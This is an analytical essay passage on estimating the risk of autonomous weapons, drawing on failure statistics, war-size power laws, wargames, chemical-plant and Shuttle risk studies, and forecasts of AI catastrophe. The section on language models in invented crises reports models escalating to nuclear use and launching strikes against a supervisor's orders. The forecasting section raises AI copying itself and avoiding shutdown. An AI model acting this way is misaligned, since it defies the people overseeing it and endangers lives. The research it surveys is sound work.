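Statisticians have a compromise, partial pooling, which treats the systems as related but not identical. It estimates each system's rate from its own record and pulls the estimate toward the group's average. A simple version is

estimated rate = (own failures + k × group rate) / (own engagements + k)

where *k* is the number of engagements that the group's experience is worth. If the systems are very similar, *k* is large and the group dominates. If they differ widely, *k* is small and each system's own record counts for more. Suppose that the group averages 1 failure in 1,000 engagements, and compare two systems that have each completed 2,000:

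| Failures in 2,000 engagements | Own record alone | Similar systems (k = 20,000) | Very different systems (k = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 850 | 1 in 380 |

Partial pooling keeps the first system from looking perfect after a short record and allows that the second may have been unlucky. But its results depend on *k*, which analysts have to estimate from how much the systems' failure rates differ, much as Kaplan and Garrick proposed for power plants. That works for pumps, which fail often. Five clean records could come from five equally good systems or from four perfect ones and a bad one, so they barely help analysts choose *k*. Someone has to judge from the designs how similar the systems are, which is a milder form of the reference class problem.

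Design changes make the shared record less useful. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times between August 1990 and February 1991, and Sullivan and colleagues warn against applying results from that war to the improved version that followed. Newer systems may change faster. Kane and Chaudhry report that Pentagon strategy calls for adopting the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. If engineers judge that each engagement with an old version is worth a fifth of one with the new version, the 10,000 pooled engagements count as 2,000, and the bound rises back to 0.15 percent.

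Selective reporting can make a pooled bound on the failure rate wrong even if every published record is true. Suppose ten countries each have a system with a real failure rate of 1 in 2,000, and each completes 2,000 engagements. About four of the ten will by luck have no failures. If only those four publish, there will be 8,000 published engagements without a failure. That gives an upper bound of about 1 in 2,700, which is lower than the real rate. Aviation largely avoids this problem because a crashed airliner is hard to hide and the law requires an investigation.

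Armed forces have a better reason for secrecy than airlines. A detailed report on what makes a seeker misidentify a civilian radar as a military one would help an enemy cause the same error deliberately. Allies can still share more with each other than they publish. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss exchanged information openly with the American investigators and had witness statements from both sides. An alliance could similarly pool records of its members' engagements and failures, have independent staff check them, and publish only the totals for each broad type of weapon.

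## How large the harm could be

Even with a complete count of attacks and accidents, an alliance could not be sure how many people the next accident might kill, because the largest accident so far is rarely the largest possible. The harm from a failure depends on how many weapons fail together and how people react, which a failure rate does not measure.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target during a campaign. The army should expect one wrong attack on average, whether or not the drones have a flaw in common. But the chance of a very bad campaign depends almost entirely on how many of their failures have a shared cause:

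| Share of each drone's failures that hit the whole fleet | At least one wrong attack | Ten or more | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 percent | 1 in 9 million | Practically never |
| 5 percent | 61 percent | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| All | 0.1 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If all failures are shared, 999 campaigns out of 1,000 will pass without a wrong attack, so the fleet will usually have a cleaner record than one whose weapons fail independently, even though it is more dangerous. Each clean campaign also counts as only one trial of the shared flaw, not 1,000 independent trials.

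Scharre calls the extreme case "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side. He thinks hacking, enemy deception, an unexpected feature of the surroundings or an ordinary software error could cause it.

A shared flaw does this much damage only if something triggers it in many weapons before anyone reacts. If the army launches 20 drones a day and checks the results each evening, it might lose control of 20 before it grounds the rest. The army could also put four different programs on 250 drones each. If the programs fail independently, a shared failure would probably cause 250 wrong attacks instead of 1,000, but the chance of such a failure rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 250. The expected number of wrong attacks is still one. Using four programs is worthwhile if 1,000 wrong attacks would be more than four times as bad as 250, which seems likely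 if the larger number could start a war. However, Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that programs from separate teams may still share some faults.

### Why past averages are too low

Some kinds of harm follow a power law, in which the probability of an event of size *x* is proportional to

x^(−α), for all x above some minimum

The larger *α* is, the more quickly events become rarer as their size increases. If *α* is 1.5, events at least 100 times larger are only 10 times rarer, so they add about 10 times as much to the total harm, and the largest events account for most of it. If *α* is 3, events at least 100 times larger are 10,000 times rarer and add little. When *α* is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite average unless something limits the size of events.

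*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates power laws with people's heights. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred Americans would probably conclude that people are tiny.

Accident records can give a misleading estimate of average harm. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 accidents with a certain weapon kill one person and the remaining one kills 10,000. The true average is about 11 deaths per accident. A record of 100 accidents has a 90 percent chance of containing only small ones, which would give an average of 1. If the record includes one large accident, its average will be about 100, which is far too high. Most armies relying on such records would therefore underestimate the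 danger, and a few would greatly overestimate it.

There are too few known accidents with autonomous weapons to estimate *α* for them. Researchers have estimated it for wars, which are relevant because a mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon could start one.

### What the sizes of wars show

Clauset studied the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in a standard database. He found that the sizes of the 51 largest were consistent with a power law with an *α* of 1.53. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer and less reliable record. They also found a very heavy tail, though the two studies measured different things:

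| | Clauset | Cirillo and Taleb |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 95 wars between states | 565 conflicts, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships |
| Years | 1823 to 2003 | 1 to 2015 |
| Deaths counted | Deaths in battle | Soldiers and civilians, sometimes including famine |
| Second World War | 16.6 million | 73 million |
| How much rarer a war ten times larger is | 3.4 times | 4.6 times |

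Taken literally, Cirillo and Taleb's power law would give wars an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than are alive. They dealt with this by stretching the scale:

z = L − H × log[(H − y) / (H − L)]

Here *y* is a war's death toll, adjusted to today's population, *L* is the smallest toll in the analysis, and *H* is the world population, 7.2 billion at the time. For most wars *z* is almost the same as *y*, but it grows without limit as *y* approaches *H*. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to *z* and converted the result back into deaths. The resulting average death toll was 1.9 to 2.9 times the average of the recorded wars, depending on the smallest war they included.

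The difference comes from wars larger than any on record. By their figures, no conflict has killed more than 19 percent of the world's population, so the calculation assumes that the same pattern continues well beyond that level. This is a reasonable way to allow for unseen disasters, but the data can't confirm the assumption.

Both studies address the "long peace", the idea that large wars have become less likely since 1945. Clauset found that wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about every 6 years before 1940 and about every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, and 62 percent of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the later period. He estimated that the calm would have to last about another 100 years to be convincing evidence that the risk had changed. Cirillo and Taleb found an average gap of 93 years between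 conflicts that killed at least 5 million people, so several decades without one are weak evidence that such conflicts have become less likely.

The record doesn't show that the danger of large wars is unchanged, either. If large wars had kept starting at the earlier rate, the chance of five or fewer starting from 1940 to 2003 would have been about 6 percent. This suggests that the rate fell, but the evidence is weaker because people chose to examine the period because it looked peaceful. Clauset concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic. Cirillo and Taleb say that the data favour neither side.

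Cirillo and Taleb adjust old death tolls to today's population, partly to compare their results with earlier work. Clauset rejects this adjustment because it assumes that wars grow in proportion to world population, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. The adjustment makes ancient wars look much larger, so it tends to produce an apparent decline in violence.

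Data on a few hundred wars are enough to show that the tail is heavy, but not to estimate precisely how common the largest wars are. Within the margin of error that Clauset gives for *α*, a war 1,000 times larger could be from 24 to 63 times rarer. Assuming that the risk is constant, he estimates a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

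The estimated harm from an autonomous weapon's unintended engagements depends heavily on whether the estimate uses the median war or the average. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 unintended engagements started a war, a figure nobody has evidence for. The median of the 95 wars between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, which would add 0.8 expected deaths to each unintended engagement. Using the average would add at least 17, more than twenty times as many, because the Second World War alone raises the average by about 175,000 deaths.

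### From one mistake to a war

It is hard to predict how large a war will become from how it begins. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, examined yearly death tolls in wars from 1946 to 2008. They found that large wars mostly became large because the fighting intensified, and that a war's length was only weakly related to its size. From one year to the next, the death toll in a civil war was about as likely to grow tenfold as to shrink tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate. The study found no such tendency in wars between states, but only 18 of those wars lasted long enough to measure.

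With autonomous weapons, people worry most about the first few minutes of a clash, which yearly figures can't show. In the usual scenario, two countries' systems meet during a crisis. One mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires, the other returns fire, and both keep reacting before any officer understands what is happening. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this fear of "flash wars" as part of a wider argument that AI will make crises less stable.

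A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose that each attack provokes an average of *r* further attacks in the next exchange of fire. After *n* exchanges, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ

Let *r* be the average number of further attacks that each attack triggers. If *r* is 0.9, one mistaken attack leads to about 10 attacks in all, even if nobody intervenes. If *r* is 1.1, it leads to about 1,300 after 50 exchanges. Machines that need ten seconds per exchange would reach that total in just over eight minutes. If a person took five minutes to approve each round, it would take more than four hours, and someone would probably have contacted the other side by then. Nobody has measured *r* for any pair of weapons, and a small error in it could change the estimate from ten attacks to over a thousand.

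People who fear a flash war often point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points, roughly 6 percent, in five minutes, then regained most of the loss in about 20. Regulators traced the fall to one very large automated sale and to trading programs that reacted to it and to one another. Prices began to recover after a futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

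The crash shows that programs from different owners can produce a result that none of the owners wanted. But the comparison with weapons also exaggerates the danger. Trading programs all use the same few markets and can trade thousands of times a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of ammunition. Two countries' weapons will trigger each other only if both countries let them return fire without human approval.

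The comparison understates the possible harm in one respect. A stock exchange has an operator who can halt all trading at once, and exchanges cancelled many of that day's strangest trades. Two hostile armies have no common operator who could stop both sides, and any deaths would be irreversible.

### Experts in invented crises

Since no flash war has happened, researchers have looked for evidence in wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes one with autonomous systems. Players chose different levels of autonomy for their machines to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the other side's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The game shows how such escalation might happen, but one game is not enough to estimate how often it would.

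*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US President while an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Some teams were told that a new AI weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and its crew's training also varied. In the second half, the President used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese crews. The team then had to respond to China, which wanted to escalate in some versions and to maintain the status quo in others.

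China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This suggests that how far a crisis escalates may depend more on the governments than on the weapon. However, with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment would usually miss a difference of 20 percentage points. The misfire was also scripted into every game, so the experiment could not show how likely a misfire is.

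### Language models in invented crises

Experts are expensive, and software can play the same crisis thousands of times. The recent studies use language models, which generate text and might be used by armies for advice. These models are very different from the target recogniser in a drone, so their choices don't show how often a drone would attack the wrong object. They are more relevant to what might happen after such an attack if officials relied on a model's advice.

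In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons. The same paper describes experiments in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

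In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86 percent. No model chose any of the eight concession options. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule Payne added to represent accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one.

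Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less escalation. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 invented situations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises where a country had to decide how far to escalate, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

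Part of the difference is that Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and at that length a 2 percent chance of nuclear use per turn would lead to it in about 28 percent of games. The rest may come from the game's design, in which two models provoke each other and one of them has to lose.

The details of a scenario can change the result just as much. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in Payne's open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Even when the researchers asked a model the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. League and Dawson (2026)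 ran a similar game between two nuclear powers in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and say the question in their title is still unanswered.

It is also unclear how well the models represent people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a game with 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their actions. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

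To estimate how often mistaken attacks would start wars, an assessor would need three numbers:

wars per year = unintended engagements per year × share that happen in a dangerous crisis × share of those that lead to war

Suppose autonomous weapons failed 10 times a year, 1 in 100 failures caused a crisis, and 1 in 100 of those crises led to war. There would be one such war every 1,000 years on average. A wargame starts after the crisis has begun, so it can help estimate only the last number. If that number were 1 in 10, there would be one war per century, and if it were 1 in 1,000, one every 10,000 years. A wargame can still reveal a route to war that nobody had considered, or show that a deadline makes players more reckless, and planners can act on either finding without knowing how often such wars would happen.

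The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, and the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Neither incident led to a war. By the reasoning testers use for trials with no failures, two such cases are consistent with a chance of war as high as 78 percent, so they are mildly reassuring at most.

### Reasons to expect less harm

Engineers can calculate what Scharre calls "damage potential" for one drone or a whole fleet. If an army never has more than 50 drones in the air, each with four missiles, a flaw they all share can cause at most 200 wrong attacks before they have to land.

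Recall signals and self-destruct devices can lower the harm further, but they don't reliably lower that maximum. Suppose all 50 drones head for the wrong targets, and each has a recall link that works 90 percent of the time. If the links fail independently, about five drones will carry on, but if the enemy is jamming the whole area, all 50 will. A self-destruct timer doesn't need a radio link, but it mainly prevents a lost weapon from doing harm later and may not stop an attack in the first few minutes.

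Supporters also expect autonomous weapons to be more precise. Colijn and Podar, who are critical of these weapons, say their greatest proposed advantage is better targeting, with fewer deaths among soldiers and civilians. Greater precision could plausibly reduce harm to bystanders. If a large bomb kills eight people when it hits the wrong house and a small drone kills two, the drone could make three times as many mistakes and still kill fewer people. But precision doesn't protect the people in a house that the software has mistaken for a command post. No published record yet shows whether autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths overall.

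Replacing crewed aircraft with machines might also make some crises less dangerous. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked seven teams, totaling 28 people with military experience, how the United States should respond if a hostile country shot down one of its reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams whose aircraft had four people on board recommended military strikes, while none of the four teams whose aircraft was a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, this split would happen by chance 1 time in 35.

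Real events sometimes follow the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Lin-Greenberg warns that wargames are not predictions, and the drones in his game had remote pilots. More importantly, his teams were reacting to the loss of a machine, whereas a government has much less reason for restraint when an autonomous weapon has killed its citizens by mistake. Governments may also send cheap drones to places where they would not have risked a crew.

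A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single new technology is usually an enabler of deterrence failures rather than their main cause. That makes it less likely that autonomous weapons alone would start a war between cautious governments. But the study found that the danger is greatest when several new technologies together worsen the usual causes of such failures.

Governments can reduce that danger without agreeing on its size. After a tabletop game about uncrewed aircraft and ships, the Center for a New American Security concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these machines even if China rejects them or agrees to them and then breaks them (Breaking Defense, 2024).

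## Why experts reach different estimates

Experts also disagree about the risks of machines that are much older and better understood than autonomous weapons. Their estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of thousands. In a few cases, researchers have compared the estimates closely enough to find out why.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from six European countries analysed the same chemical plant in an EU-funded exercise called ASSURANCE. The plant stored ammonia, which is toxic, in a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank and ten smaller pressurised tanks. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the teams received the same documents, could visit the site and saw the answers to one another's questions. Each team looked for possible accidents and estimated how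 often they would happen and how far the gas would spread. All the teams also analysed eleven agreed scenarios so that the organisers could compare their results directly.

For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, the estimates ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. The published assumptions of two teams account for most of that difference:

| | One team | Another team | Ratio |
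|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pipe that could break | 100 metres | 900 metres | 9 |
| Hours in use each year | 20 | 8,760 | 438 |
| Ruptures per metre per year of use | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 2 |
| Resulting frequency | Once in 44 million years | Once in 5,600 years | About 7,900 |

These two teams' estimates of how often such pipes break differed only by a factor of two. Most of the gap came from their different figures for how long the pipe was in use, which the plant's staff could have provided.

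The organisers then gave every team the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. This worked very well for pipes and much less well for other equipment:

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The ten-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| A four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
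| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as one to two orders of magnitude except in the truck arm, but their own figures also put the ship arm and the truck's tank outside that range. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

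The highest figure for the truck arm came from a team that divided the accident into four causes: the arm could break, the truck could move, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for arm breakage, so the team guessed the other three probabilities, and these guesses made up most of the total. Without this team's figure, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues call the figure exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be, but trucks do sometimes drive off while still connected. An estimate that leaves out a cause for lack of data treats its probability as zero.

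The teams also meant different things by the same words. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed that 40 percent of the roof failed. Estimates of the distance at which half an hour's exposure to the gas would still kill 1 percent of people ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk.

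The six teams that calculated frequencies agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six placed the bursting of a truck's tank among the least likely, and four ranked the ship arm as the most likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent things had to go wrong, without considering how likely each one was, and reached nearly the opposite ranking. It put the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship arm among the least likely.

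A planner keeping homes out of the lethal zone around a pressurised tank would have drawn the line at 570 metres on one team's advice and at 3,800 metres on another's. The planner would also have learned little from each team's own margin of error. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the teams' stated margins were much narrower than the differences between their estimates.

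### The Space Shuttle before and after Challenger

Finding out which team was right about the pipe would take 50 million years. The Space Shuttle flew 135 times, which is enough to test some of the estimates people made for it.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

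There was more than one management figure. A later director of Shuttle operations said that NASA's estimate before the accident had been 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Immediately after the accident, a contractor working for NASA calculated 1 in 78. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight and a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. If the risk was the same on every flight, the estimates compare with this record as follows:

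| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98 percent | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8 percent | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 79 percent | 39 percent |
| 1 in 78 | 73 percent | 52 percent |

The full record makes the managers' figures untenable, but the first 24 flights gave little reason to doubt them. Someone who had thought the engineers and the managers equally likely to be right would, after those flights, have given the managers a 56 percent chance of being right. The next flight killed seven people, and only then would the same person have favored the engineers, giving them a 99.9 percent chance.

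The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of NASA's later risk estimates for the early flights: a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine, and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely, so either it was lucky or the later estimates are somewhat too high. *Shuttle Risk Progression* explains that NASA calculated these estimates with its current risk model and what it had learned from 30 years of flights. Analysts in 1981 knew far less about what could go wrong.

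Managers and engineers worked for the same agency on the same machine, so a lack of shared data can't be the whole explanation. Feynman suggested that managers may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed their estimate because they were out of touch with their own engineers. An outsider who sees only the estimate can't tell which explanation is right, and better communication would help only if the managers were out of touch.

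### Two months of argument about AI

Estimates of whether AI will destroy humanity cannot be checked against past cases, but the most careful attempts to find out why people disagree have focused on them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in earlier contests, mostly on questions about world politics. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the medians were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

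The participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither side changed its estimates much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe than if they simply weigh evidence, especially on questions where they will never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

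Some critics thought the two sides had not talked enough, so the institute chose 22 people for a closer exchange in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this exchange. Eleven people were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI and included AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held about 35 moderated video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

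By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments had begun to take AI more seriously that spring, not because of the sceptics' arguments. The highest estimate among the sceptics, 2 percent, was still below the lowest in the worried group, 2.4 percent.

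How far apart the groups were depended heavily on the question:

| What might happen | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
| AI kills over 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1 percent | 32 percent |
| AI has at least one of several very bad effects in the next 1,000 years | 30 percent | 40 percent |

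The definition of an existential catastrophe was strict. Humanity had to die out, or spend at least a million years with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy. A sceptic could expect AI to kill billions and still give this a low probability, because some people in remote places would probably survive and rebuild. The question in the last row includes milder outcomes, such as half the population dying or most people becoming miserable, and allows much more time. The two groups nearly agreed on that question.

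Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the worried group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups also started from different reference classes. Sceptics tended to compare AI with other changes in history, most of which were slow and none of which wiped out humanity. The worried group compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and many large animals died out. Both comparisons use real events, and more research on past extinctions would not show which one suits AI. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics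 wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The small effect is partly a matter of arithmetic. If someone's beliefs are consistent, then

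estimate now = (chance of "yes" × estimate after "yes") + (chance of "no" × estimate after "no")

For example, a worried participant might start with an estimate of 25 percent and see a 20 percent chance of good news. She would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent if the news came and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 25 percent, which is where she started. She can expect her estimate to change, but if she expected it to move toward the sceptics' on average, she should have lowered it already.

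Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, both groups underestimated progress in AI. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and there the experts were further off. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how much long-term danger they saw. The results give a sceptic a reason to expect faster progress in AI, but they don't establish which group to trust about extinction.

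In more recent surveys, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in 2026 when AI would beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports another survey, run from 19 May to 10 June, in which both groups thought it more likely than not that AI would drive a major harmful event by 2050. These results fit the earlier finding that people who differ widely about extinction can agree about lesser disasters, but they don't show that anyone was persuaded, because the panels were not the 22 people from 2023.

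### Which disagreements more data would settle

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast interviews about AI risk, sorts the disputed claims into definitions, facts, causes and morals. For someone who has to produce a number, a finer division is more useful. Two assessors of the same autonomous weapon could differ for any of these reasons:

| Source of the difference | How it might arise with a weapon | Would more data remove it? |
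|---|---|---|
| Definition | Only one assessor counts attacks on the right target that kill too many bystanders | No, but agreeing on the wording would |
| Time horizon | One gives a figure per attack, the other per year of war | No, but a shared unit would, if they also agree on how much use to expect |
| Scenarios included | Only one allows for an enemy who sends false signals | Partly, since trials and accidents reveal missing scenarios |
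| Reference class | One compares the weapon with older munitions, the other with image-recognition software | Only when the weapon has a long record of its own |
| Prior | One trusts the manufacturer before any trials, the other doesn't | Yes, but perhaps very slowly |
| Incentives | One works for the manufacturer, the other for a group that opposes the weapon | Only if somebody independent collects the data |
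| Values | One deliberately rounds every doubtful figure upward | No |

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people must have the same estimate if they start with the same prior, and each knows the other's estimate and knows that the other knows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophy paper, points out that the doubtful assumption is identical priors. Two honest engineers who have worked on different weapons will seldom share a prior, so they can both follow the rules of probability perfectly and still disagree until they have enough trials in common.

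Values are the hardest source of disagreement to detect because they can look like estimates. In the ammonia exercise, the team with the very high figure for the truck arm also gave the highest estimate in seven of the eleven scenarios after the organisers had standardised the assumptions. It may have known something the others didn't, or it may have preferred to err on the side of caution. Caution is reasonable for a safety analyst, but it means the team's figures can't be properly compared with those of a team that aimed for its best guess. A better practice is to publish the best guess first and add the safety margin openly.

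People with very different estimates can also want the same policy. One sceptic in the 2023 exchange wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should prompt the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

### Two assessors and one drone

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking experts how often autonomous weapons will attack the wrong target or how many people such accidents will kill. The 2026 forecasts of harm from AI cover the technology in general. How much experts disagree about this risk is therefore unknown, and people who describe them as divided are inferring it from speeches, articles and official positions, few of which contain a number.

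An invented case shows how little two people might really disagree despite reporting very different figures. Suppose that both accept a test result in which a drone's software picks the wrong target once in 100,000 attacks. The first assessor reports that figure. The second makes three changes:

1. She counts strikes on the correct target that kill far too many bystanders, which both assessors would put at 4 in 100,000. The total is now 5 in 100,000.
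2. She adds 15 in 100,000 for attacks in which the enemy deceives the drone. The total is now 20 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,000.
3. She reports the chance of at least one unintended engagement in a year with 10,000 attacks, which is 86 percent.

A newspaper could report that one expert puts the risk at 0.001 percent and another at 86 percent. Their only factual disagreement is about how often the enemy will deceive the drone. If they agreed on the wording and the unit, they could focus on that question, perhaps by hiring people to try to deceive the drone.

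Armed forces could measure the factual differences by repeating the ammonia exercise with a weapon. Several teams, including some from outside the ministry, would work separately from the same design documents, trial results and expected missions. In a second round, they would all use the same definitions and exposure. The remaining spread in their estimates would show how much to trust a single team's figure. The European experience suggests that the teams should also list all their assumptions, so that an official can see which ones affect the result most. Secrecy would limit who could take part, but it would not prevent the exercise.

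### Who has to prove what

Public arguments about autonomous weapons mix estimates of risk with views about who should have to show what. The main positions look roughly like this:

| Group | Factual claims | What it wants before use |
|---|---|---|
| US defence officials | Testing and review can make unintended engagements acceptably rare, and going without a better weapon also costs lives | Tests and approval by senior officials |
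| Reliability engineers | Trials can support modest claims about a fixed version in known conditions, but not claims of extreme reliability | Evidence from whoever makes the claim |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Users can't adequately predict the effects of some autonomous weapons | A ban on those weapons and on any that target people, with strict limits on the rest |
| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | Machines will misjudge people and situations, and humans will lose control | A treaty that requires meaningful human control and bans machines that target people |

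Members of each group also disagree with one another. Among US officials, Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, would let AI decide whom to kill only if it were shown to meet certain conditions, while Hegseth gives more weight to the dangers of delay.

Several of the disagreements among experts are factual, such as whether tired soldiers make more mistakes than autonomous weapons, and evidence could narrow these disagreements. The Red Cross's 2021 objection to unpredictable weapons is also partly factual. A weapon that attacked only ships, in a small area of open sea and for a short time, could meet the limits the Red Cross proposes.

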